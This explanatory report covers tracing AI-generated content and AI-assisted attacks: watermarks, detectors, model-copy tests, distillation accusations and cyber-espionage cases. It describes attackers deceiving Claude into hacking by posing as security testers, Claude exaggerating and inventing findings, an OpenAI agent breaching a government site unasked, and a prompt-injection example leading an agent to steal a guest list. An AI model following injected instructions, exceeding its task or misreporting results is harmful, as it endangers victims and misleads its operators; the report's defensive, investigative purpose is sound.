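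The deepest difference may be what each side hopes to gain. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted rough parity and knew each could destroy the other. Daley argues that if the leader in AI expects a lasting monopoly, it has little reason to accept monitoring. Daley sees better prospects for a modest agreement to give advance warning of large training runs, provided neither side expects a small lead to last.

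## Tracing outputs and copied models to their source

Tracing a suspicious text or image means asking whether AI made it, which model was used, and who used it, and each question needs its own evidence. Suppose a company receives a forged letter that appears to come from its bank. Software that recognises AI writing may show that a machine probably wrote the letter, but many models write in a similar style, so it may not identify which one. A hidden mark in the text might show that the model was Claude, which would still leave a huge number of possible users. The developer's records might then lead to an account, but the account holder may be a reseller rather than the person who generated the letter.

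### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a simple version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). The watermark slightly changes how the software picks each token from the model's scores:

1. A secret key and the preceding token determine a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
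2. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
3. It picks a token as usual, then makes a new split for the next one.

Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. A human writer doesn't know the lists, so only the share expected by chance should be green. The detector measures how far the text departs from that:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g)).

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the number of all tokens, and g is the green share expected by chance. If 130 of 200 tokens are green and g is 0.5, then

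z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2.

The 2023 paper uses a z-score threshold of 4, which text without a watermark should exceed about three times in 100,000. A publisher who checked a million human-written documents would wrongly flag about 30. The true number may be higher because the z-score relies on an approximation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports more false alarms than the formula predicts and recommends an exact test, which requires the software to colour each token independently.

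### Length, editing and predictable text

The bonus has much effect only when the model gives green and red words similar scores. If a green word and a red word are equally likely, a bonus of 2 raises the green word's chance from 50% to 88%. If the red word's score is 10 points higher, as it might be for "4" after "2 + 2 =", the green word's chance stays below 0.04% even with the bonus.

Predictable text therefore contains fewer extra green tokens, and detection requires more text. When g is 0.5, a text with a green share of s reaches a z-score of 4 after (2 / (s − 0.5))² tokens.

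| Green share | Illustrative case | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The software bans red tokens completely | 16 |
| 65% | The 200-token example | 178 |
| 57.5% | The same text after someone replaces half the tokens | 711 |
| 52% | Text with few free choices, such as much computer code | 10,000 |

Halving the excess over 50% quadruples the length needed. Real editing does more damage than the third row suggests, because each list depends on the preceding token, so replacing one word can also change the colour of the next.

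### SynthID-Text and Claude's watermark

A bonus for green tokens makes them more likely than the model calculated. Companies have since adopted methods that change only the source of the randomness used to pick each token. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces this approach to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

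SynthID-Text chooses each token through a small tournament. In the simplest case, the software draws two candidates from the model's usual distribution and calculates a 0 or a 1 for each, using a secret key, the preceding few tokens and the candidate itself. A 1 beats a 0, and the software breaks ties at random. If the candidates are different, the winner has a 1 three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time in ordinary text. If they are the same, the tournament adds no signal. Real versions use several keys and more rounds, and the detector averages the results over the whole text.

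Readers don't seem to notice watermarks in text. Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference between their ratings and those of other users.

The mark indicates only that Claude probably took part in writing the text. It contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. It also can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If someone writes an essay in Polish and Claude translates it into English, the translation carries the mark throughout, because Claude chose every English word.

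Stan objected in The Next Web's *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026) that the watermark could flag text Claude had merely proofread, which the EU's law exempts from marking. A day later, Anthropic answered questions of this kind by explaining that the mark can attach only to the words Claude changes, which may be too few to detect. That is probably right when Claude corrects a few commas, but an author who accepts many rewritten sentences could still get a positive result.

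Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but that replacing every word will. OpenAI's tests also showed that editing can weaken the watermark it is adding to ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU (Southern, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, 2026).

Forgery is a more serious problem for attribution than removal, since it could implicate the wrong model. A study for the European Commission (2026) therefore treats resistance to forgery as part of a watermark's reliability. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović and colleagues used a model's answers to learn how to forge or remove several green-list watermarks, succeeding more than 80% of the time on average, for under $50. That rate may not apply to Claude's scheme, which is different, but the study is a good reason not to treat a detected watermark as proof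 by itself.

### Looking for a watermark without the key

Outsiders can't run the normal watermark test without the key or access to the provider's detector, but they can look for side effects in the model's choices. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried this on Claude Fable, which Anthropic said was watermarked.

The published test asks a model to repeat a phrase that ends in a number and then choose one of four words. Under a keyed watermark, the number should push the choice in the same direction regardless of the rest of the phrase. The test found no such effect in ten set-ups. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text doesn't mark a token if the same preceding tokens have come up before. If the provider's software also counts tokens in the prompt, making the model copy from the prompt turns off the watermark on the token being tested. Desyatirikov confirmed this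 on an open-weight Qwen model, though that doesn't show how Claude's software works.

A redesigned test made the model assemble a 40-digit number itself and then choose a fruit. The share of answers that named Fable's favourite fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points on two Claude models without a declared watermark. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some numbers more often than others. That broke a rule Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the official result was inconclusive.

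Stronger evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed the two comparison models as watermarked. On identical prompts, Sonnet 5's variation had risen from 12 to 47 points, in a pattern that closely matched Fable's, while Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear shift. A large shift alone isn't enough to show a watermark, since an unmarked Qwen model had also reached 59 points on this test. The change in Sonnet 5 makes a watermark the most likely explanation, but only Anthropic's own detector could confirm it. A negative result from an outside test is much weaker evidence, because the test also found nothing on models that Anthropic says are marked.

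### Signed records and marks in images and sound

Files can carry more information than plain text. C2PA is an open standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The record can include which tool made the file and when. The signature lets anyone check who issued the record and whether it has changed since. AI companies, camera makers and news organisations use the standard.

The record is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists screenshots, resizing and ordinary uploads among the causes. OpenAI has therefore also embedded Google's SynthID watermark in the pixels of its images since May 2026. The watermark is more likely than the record to survive a screenshot, but it contains less information. OpenAI added SynthID to its audio in July.

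OpenAI runs a public tool that looks for both signals. A positive result shows that OpenAI's tools generated or exported the file, but not who used them or whether the content is true. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the file might predate the marks or come from an unsupported product, or editing might have damaged them. OpenAI lists compression, cropping and noise as possible causes of damage, but its guidance gives no failure rates, so an investigator can't calculate how likely it is that a file without marks came from OpenAI's tools.

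Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, Tarre reported in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a detector that anyone can use on images, video and audio from Google or partners including OpenAI and Nvidia. Because several companies share the technology, an investigator also has to establish which company's watermark the detector found.

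### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Providers don't have to mark content that was in circulation before August, as another firm, Cobalt, points out. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

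A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The European Commission has judged it adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show that they comply, while other companies have to show that their own methods are good enough. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, 103 of them as providers. The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

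DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains that the code calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on most content, because no single technique is good enough. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only one layer of marking. Signatories must ban their users from deliberately removing marks. According to the press-standards body IPTC, signatories must also preserve marks on files that people feed into their systems, as far as is technically feasible.

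Providers must also offer a detector, normally free of charge. They may restrict text detectors to verified experts because the results are less reliable. The public may therefore be unable to check a marked document. Byrne reported on 2 December in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public tools. Even an investigator with access may have to try each company's detector, since the code's deadline for making watermark detection work across companies is 2 February 2027.

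None of this requires providers to identify their users. Logging is optional under the code, and providers can't use it as a substitute for marks.

### Recognising a model by its style

Text without a usable mark may still have a recognisable style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source correctly for 97.1% of new answers. Much of the signal came from word choice, and some of it remained after another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text.

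The 97.1% accuracy applies only to choosing among those five models. Such a classifier would still attribute text from a sixth model to one of the five. If 20% of the texts in an investigation came from models that weren't in its training data, its overall accuracy would fall to about 78%. Adding "none of these" as a possible answer would help, but it would also introduce new errors. Developers release new versions every few months, so any such tool needs frequent retraining.

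Most commercial detectors are built for the simpler task of telling whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Early ones did this badly. In OpenAI's tests, its 2023 classifier caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. OpenAI warned that it was unreliable on code and short passages, and withdrew it within six months.

Later tools are much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found error rates close to zero for one commercial detector, Pangram, even on text that other software had altered to sound more human. But these results don't carry over to other detectors. In 2024 Dugan and colleagues tested a range of them on a benchmark called RAID and found that they were easily fooled by text from unfamiliar models and by deliberate alterations. An investigator should ask for error rates measured on the same kind of text as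 the evidence, because a detector's error rate on student essays is a poor guide to its error rate on code.

### From a model to a user

A provider that keeps its outputs can search them for a passage. A long exact match shows which account received the text and when, which is far more specific evidence than a watermark provides. A small edit can defeat an exact search, though the provider could also look for close matches. The provider may have deleted the records, and the account may belong to a company with thousands of employees, so a match may not identify the person responsible. Logs matter even more when someone uses a model for an attack. A cooperating provider could also offer a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the text.

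A watermark could in principle also identify the user. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) addresses this problem. The simplest approach would be to give every user a different key, but the detector would then have to try every key. With a million users and a false alarm rate of 3 in 100,000 per key, each text would wrongly match about 30 users.

To keep the chance of any false match near 1%, the detector would need a false-match rate of one in 100 million per key. In the green-list scheme, that means raising the threshold from 4 to about 5.6, so a text with 65% green tokens would need about 350 tokens instead of 178. Privacy is probably a bigger obstacle than this modest increase in length, because everything a person wrote with the model would carry a hidden identifier. Anthropic says explicitly that its watermark contains no such identifier.

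### Why open-weight models are harder to trace

SynthID-Text and the green-list scheme add their marks through the software that picks tokens. The user of an open-weight model can choose software that adds no mark, and the developer has no logs.

A developer could instead train the watermark into the weights. Gu and colleagues showed in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024) that a model can learn to produce watermarked text without special software. But the ability faded when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary text, and fine-tuning is one of the main reasons people download open-weight models.

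Writing style is still evidence, but it is also less reliable here. Thousands of people may have fine-tuned the same model, and each version writes a little differently.

### Testing whether one model's weights come from another

Published weights do let an investigator check whether one model is a modified copy of another. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so two models that share an origin have much more similar weights than two that started from different random weights.

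Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). The test relies on the units inside a model having no natural order. If two models are unrelated, unit 17 in one should be no more similar to unit 17 in the other than to any other unit. The tester measures how similar the matching units are, then shuffles the numbering of one model and measures again, repeating this 999 times. If the original order gives a higher similarity than every shuffled one, the chance of that result with unrelated models is 1 in 1,000.

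The researchers compared 210 pairs of open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Someone trying to hide a copy could renumber its units without changing how it behaves, so the researchers also designed a test that first pairs up units with similar activity. This version still works after renumbering, but it no longer gives an exact probability.

A match doesn't show who copied whom, since both models could descend from a third. It may not show wrongdoing either, because many licences allow people to build on open-weight models. The test also requires both sets of weights, and a company that suspects a competitor's private model was copied from its own won't have the competitor's weights.

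### Fingerprints in a model's behaviour

An investigator who has access only to a model's answers can look for a planted fingerprint. To plant one, the developer trains its model to give odd replies to a few secret prompts. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each reply, it would have a 1 in 10^15 chance of giving five, assuming the replies are independent. The developer should hand over a commitment to the prompts before any dispute, because otherwise a sceptic could object that it had searched for coincidences afterwards. A copier may remove the fingerprint through further training.

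A model without a planted fingerprint can still be traced to its parent by comparing their outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena measured how often a suspect model chose the same next token as its supposed parent, and compared this with how often unrelated models agreed. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the pairs they flagged were related, and they flagged 80% to 90% of all related pairs.

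The comparison with unrelated models is essential. Suppose a suspect model agrees with its supposed parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts. If unrelated models agree on 50% of prompts, the formula for green tokens gives a z-score of 7.6, which is overwhelming evidence that the two are related. If unrelated models agree on 60%, because developers train on much the same web pages, the z-score is only 1.3.

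Distillation is harder to prove than copying. The new model can start from its own random weights, in which case testing the weights reveals nothing. But it trains on the other model's answers, and can learn a watermark from them. The trace may be faint, but the investigator can generate as much text as necessary from the suspect model. Even if only 53% of the tokens were green, the z-score would reach 4 after about 4,400 tokens.

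Even a clear trace would have an innocent explanation, because the web contains a lot of chatbot-written text and a developer who collected it in good faith would pick up the same pattern. Evidence about who requested the answers is therefore much more useful.

### Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese companies

Anthropic published evidence of that kind on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies went through services that resell access. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of other customers.

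| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence linking the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, coordination of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

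The accounts attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions.

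The evidence in this case varies in strength. Shared payments and synchronised requests are good evidence that one group controlled many accounts. Metadata that points to named researchers is good evidence of who that group was, if Anthropic interpreted it correctly. The requests also suggest a purpose. Some were prompts for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which at that volume is useful as training data and for little else.

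The evidence is weakest on whether the answers were used to train a finished model, since the post doesn't report a test showing that any released model had learned from Claude. If an average exchange produced 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek would have collected about 300 million tokens and MiniMax about 26 billion. DeepSeek's total would be tiny compared with the trillions of words in a full training run, though it could still matter for fine-tuning.

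Outsiders can't verify much of this because Anthropic describes the metadata but doesn't publish it. Publishing it could expose customers and help others avoid detection. Anthropic also competes with the three companies it accuses, and it uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

Anthropic's accusation is narrower than some coverage implied. Fortune (2026) reported an alleged violation of "corporate law", but Anthropic's post refers to its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic also describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method that developers routinely apply to their own models.

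OpenAI accused DeepSeek before Anthropic did. It said in January 2025 that it had some evidence of distillation from its models, and it repeated the charge to a US House committee in February 2026. DeepSeek's researchers responded to the earlier claim in 2025, during *Nature*'s review of their paper on the R1 model. They said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but that its base model had trained on web pages that may include AI-written text. Training on such pages is a plausible explanation for why a model sounds like ChatGPT, but it doesn't address Anthropic's later claim, which is based on accounts and requests rather than on similar answers.

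The kind of training record Shavit proposed could settle whether Claude's answers were used to train a particular model, if it linked the training data to its source. But a company accused by a foreign competitor has little reason to hand one over.

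## Attributing AI-assisted attacks

Account records like those Anthropic used to accuse the three Chinese AI companies can also help identify hackers. A cyberattack leaves traces on the victim's network, on the servers the attacker used and, if the attacker used a commercial AI model, in the records of the company that runs it. Investigators combine these traces to judge who was responsible. AI has made some older traces less useful and created new ones.

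### From a machine to a state

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides an investigation into three layers. The technical layer covers how the attacker got in and what happened next. At the operational layer, analysts combine those findings with other information, such as political events, and compare several explanations. At the strategic layer, senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one layer to the next, because malicious code can show how a break-in worked but rarely the motive.

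Several kinds of technical trace can connect an attack to a known group:

- Attackers reuse servers and web addresses to save time and money.
- They also reuse code. Researchers were reasonably certain that the authors of Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also wrote the spying program Duqu, because the two shared modules that weren't widely available.
- Many keep office hours. In 2014, US prosecutors noted that five accused Chinese officers had switched off their control servers at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time.
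- Some leave traces of their language. The spying program Careto contained Spanish slang, and its authors had built it on computers with Spanish settings.

These traces often lead only to a machine. Investigators then have to find out who used it, which organisation that person worked for, and whether a state was behind the organisation.

| Question | Usual evidence | What an AI provider may add | What can mislead |
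|---|---|---|---|
| Which machine? | Network addresses, malware | Login addresses | VPNs, hijacked servers |
| Which person? | Reused usernames, photos | Account and payment details | Stolen or invented identities |
| Which organisation? | Shared tools, working hours | Work reports, linked accounts | Contractors, planted clues |
| Which state? | Targets, intercepted messages | Orders pasted into prompts | Firms with several clients |

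Investigators can link a machine to an organisation through a person. In a 2014 case that Rid and Buchanan describe, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike started with the username "cpyy", which appeared in several break-ins. Registration data connected it to a man named Chen Ping. Chen's online photo albums showed military hats and a building in Shanghai that the researcher identified as the headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

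Identifying the state behind an attack usually takes evidence from outside the network. After hackers broke into US defence and research computers in 1998, American investigators attributed the break-ins to Russia using intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings. Few companies can collect evidence like that, so governments are better placed to identify the state responsible.

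### Confidence and false flags

Because investigators are rarely certain, Rid and Buchanan recommend wording that expresses probability. American intelligence agencies use a scale on which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. They state separately how much confidence they have in the evidence.

A false flag is evidence planted to implicate someone else. Language and working hours are both easy to fake. Suppose that investigators start with a 10% suspicion of group A and then find three clues that point to it. Each clue appears in 80% of A's attacks and 16% of everyone else's. If the clues are independent, all three appear in 51.2% of A's attacks and 0.41% of the others, and the chance that A is responsible is

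0.1 × 0.512 / (0.1 × 0.512 + 0.9 × 0.0041) ≈ 93%.

Now suppose that 5% of the other attackers imitate A and plant all three clues. The clues then appear together in about 5.4% of the other attacks, and the chance that A is responsible falls to 51%. A fourth clue of the same kind wouldn't help, since an imitator would plant that one too. An intercepted call between the people who ordered the attack would help a lot. These percentages are invented, and Rid and Buchanan doubt that anyone can reduce attribution to a formula.

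### Which clues AI weakens

An attacker can use a model to write fluent messages in a language they barely know, without the slang and mistakes that exposed earlier groups. Code has become less distinctive too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage group. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Each rewrite changes the file's hash, which investigators often use to link attacks.

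An attack's sophistication is also a weaker clue to who carried it out than it used to be. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state, but Anthropic considers this no longer reliable. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations, and got inside at least 14. Some attacks still need resources that AI can't supply. For example, whoever built Stuxnet probably needed real centrifuges to test it on, which few groups could obtain.

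AI may also increase the number of cases. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% of them had used AI to write malware or similar tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic's team took ten days to map one large campaign. At that pace, one team would need about 23 years to investigate each account separately, although one group may control many accounts.

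### What an AI provider can see

An AI provider may see an operation while its organisers are still planning it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) draws some of its best evidence from work reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to write or edit. OpenAI concluded that one group of accounts probably belonged to staff at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. These operators had been posting as Americans who blamed data centres for high electricity prices.

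Saved instructions can connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. Anthropic found that influence operators reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

Account records can also point to the wrong person. The French-speaking hacktivist used stolen API keys (the credentials that let a customer's software use a model) for a month and mixed the attack traffic with the owners' traffic. An investigator who relied on the account name would have blamed an innocent customer. To distinguish two users of one key, a provider has to compare details such as their network addresses and the kinds of requests they make.

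### GTG-1002

The best-known case is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers, whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

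People chose the targets and persuaded Claude that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then explored the networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

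Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests, which reached several a second. But Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so any work that people did elsewhere would lower the share. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that outside experts were also sceptical. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results. The percentage hardly affects who was responsible, because people selected the victims and authorised the attacks.

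Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence, but its report gave no evidence for that link. Jacob Klein of Anthropic later described some of the evidence to CyberScoop:

- The infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese attackers. This could be the strongest evidence, but outsiders can't check it.
- The targets matched the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. A contractor hoping to sell stolen data to the ministry might have chosen the same ones.
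- The operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. The hours alone would also fit Taiwan or Singapore, which share China's time zone, and an attacker could fake the whole pattern.

Klein said that there was more evidence he couldn't disclose.

Critics objected most to the lack of indicators of compromise, which are details such as server addresses and file hashes that help others look for the same attacker. One security consultant quoted by The Stack complained that Anthropic hadn't provided any. BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no reply. Toby Murray made a similar criticism in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. China's foreign ministry said that Anthropic had made accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese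 hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, uses the more cautious phrase "likely China nexus".

Anthropic's logs are good evidence that someone used Claude to attack these organisations. The link to the Chinese state is plausible, but outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic on it. Publishing more detail carries risks, as it did in the distillation case. However, such reports routinely include indicators of compromise, and Anthropic published them for several cases in September 2026.

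### Cases from 2026

Investigators in later cases have often identified the operators more convincingly than they have identified the people who gave the orders. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes one such case, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark".

| Case | Who the provider thinks was involved | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
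| GTG-20006 (Anthropic) | A Russian-speaking operator, consistent with the group Midnight Blizzard | The operator's real name |
| GTG-10007 (Anthropic) | Chinese speakers probably living in Changsha, two of them students | Whether anyone gave them orders |
| GTG-54002 (Anthropic) | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Its clients |
| "Tech and Tariffs" (OpenAI) | Accounts probably from China that used terms common in its public security system | The operators' institution |
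| "Dark Clark" (OpenAI) | Operators apparently in Russia, with possible links to an organisation called Politology | Who received their reports |

The attribution of GTG-20006 has some outside support. The US and British governments link Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Microsoft described one of the attackers' methods, using hotel Wi-Fi to deliver malware, two months before Anthropic did. Confirming a method is weaker evidence than confirming who used it, since other groups can copy the method.

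GTG-10007 is harder to interpret. The group targeted about 50 organisations, studied foreign governments' networks and collected the kind of military information a state would want. But it concentrated its hands-on hacking on victims inside China, which seems odd for a foreign spying operation. One of the students had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The students could have been working for the state, or building skills and a collection of exploits to sell.

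GTG-54002 shows how a commercial service can hide its clients. Anthropic connected about 70 apparently independent news sites to LKM Company through shared infrastructure. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles, some supporting opposing political sides. Anthropic suspected that some clients had an interest in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but couldn't confirm who they were and found no evidence that a government was directing the work.

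In "Dark Clark", the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also appeared to control a fake research centre, whose staff in Latin America apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Interviewing the staff might therefore have led investigators only to "Mia Clark", the centre's invented head. Anthropic had separately linked Politology to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, after a tip from outside researchers. It is encouraging that two companies linked different accounts to the same organisation, though both may have relied on the same public reporting.

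Journalists can check some claims without access to a provider's logs. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced that the company had banned accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community in Israel. The institute insisted it was a legitimate think tank. But Fortune (2026) found that one author listed on its website hadn't known about the listing, and that other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. These findings support the claim that the institute misrepresented itself, but don't show who ran it.

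In September, three US agencies, including the FBI, also accused Chinese AI companies of systematically distilling American models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of the same thing that week. The agencies' statement is stronger evidence if they used their own intelligence than if they relied on evidence from American AI companies.

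### When the attacker runs the model

Much of the new evidence is unavailable when an attacker runs an open-weight model on its own machines. No provider has the prompts, account details or payment records, and none can notice the attack early, ban the user or warn the victims. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" favours Chinese open-weight models run locally.

Investigators can still examine the victim's network, the attacker's servers and the choice of targets. If they seize the attacker's computers, they may also find saved prompts and logs. An attacker who rents chips leaves billing records with a cloud company.

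Provider reports are a biased sample of AI-assisted attacks because they only cover people who used a commercial model and got caught. The number of Chinese or Russian cases in them is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks each country carries out, especially if its most careful operators avoid American models.

### AI as an investigator

Anthropic's team used Claude extensively to analyse the data from GTG-1002. AI can search far more records than people can, but it can also make the kinds of mistakes that Claude made when the attackers used it. Investigators therefore have to check its findings against the original logs.

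*AURA* (2025) measured how well AI can attribute attacks. It describes a system in which several AI agents work together to identify an attacker from more than 150 known groups.

| Question and model | Right on the first guess | Right within two guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Which group? GPT-4o | 63% | 73% |
| Which group? Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 67% |
| Which country? Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 100% |

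The best first guess was wrong about the group 37% of the time, and Claude was wrong about the country 17% of the time. The scores are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests a test of about 30 cases. With so few cases, the true accuracy for naming a group could plausibly be from 46% to 78%. Newer models may do much better, but their training data may also include published reports about the attacks in the test.

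A system's accuracy on known groups doesn't show how it would handle a new group or a false flag. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026) addresses malware from groups that a classifier hasn't seen before. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) treats spotting false flags as a separate task from naming the attacker. This is sensible because a system that is good at matching clues to known groups could be especially easy to fool with planted clues. For now, AI seems better suited to suggesting suspects than to supporting a public accusation.

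### Drones and autonomous weapons

After a physical attack, investigators who recover a drone can read the markings on its chips and motors, then ask the manufacturers who bought those parts. This may identify who built the drone, but the builder may have sold it to someone else. A familiar design is weaker evidence, because designs can be stolen. GTG-20006, for example, took a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and worked out its parts and suppliers.

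Defenders can sometimes trace a remotely piloted drone's radio signals to its operator. A drone that finds its target with onboard software may not need a radio link. Without one, investigators have to rely more on the launch site, the flight path, and any mission data or software left in the drone's memory.

### When a state is legally responsible

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which largely reflect customary law, a state is legally responsible for an act only if the act counts as the state's own and breaches one of its international obligations. Calling a group "state-sponsored" therefore doesn't settle whether the state is legally responsible for what the group did.

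Whether the act counts as the state's own depends on who carried it out:

- The official acts of soldiers, intelligence officers and other state bodies count, even if they exceed their orders.
- A private group's act counts if the group was following the state's instructions, or if the state directed or controlled that act.
- Other private acts can count if the state later acknowledges them and adopts them as its own.

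Courts have required a high degree of control before attributing an armed group's acts to a state. In 1986, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it didn't attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because the evidence didn't show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999, a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of "overall control" to organised armed groups, but in 2007 the ICJ declined to use that test for state responsibility.

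Under the stricter standard, an order to break into a particular network would probably be enough, but paying a hacking company or giving it tools probably would not. If an operator pasted such an order into a chatbot, the provider's logs could contain evidence that was once available mainly to intelligence agencies. Using AI for most of the work makes little difference to this test if a person chose the target and approved the attack, as in GTG-1002. The test is harder to apply to attacks that no human ordered.

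A claim can still fail on the second requirement. International law doesn't clearly prohibit espionage as such, so even conclusive proof that China's government ordered the GTG-1002 campaign might not establish that it broke the law.

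## Tracing an autonomous agent to its operator

An AI agent can break into a system that nobody told it to attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into an Australian government website, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Because nobody ordered that attack, an investigator has to ask whose agent it was, what its instructions were, and who could have stopped it.

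### One action, several candidates

Suppose Ana asks a travel agency's AI agent to find a hotel near a conference. The agency built the agent on a model from an AI developer. While reading hotel reviews, the agent finds hidden instructions to download a hotel's guest list, and it follows them by exploiting a flaw in the hotel's website. Security researchers call this kind of hijacking "prompt injection."

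Ana set the task. The agency decided what the agent could do without approval, the developer trained a model that obeyed the hidden text, and a stranger wrote that text. Any of them might bear some responsibility, and each holds different evidence, as do several bystanders:

| Who holds the record | What it contains | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Web server log | When the requests came, and from which network address |
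| Cloud provider | Rental records | Which customer was using that address |
| Travel agency | The task, the pages read, each step taken | Where the instruction to take the list came from |
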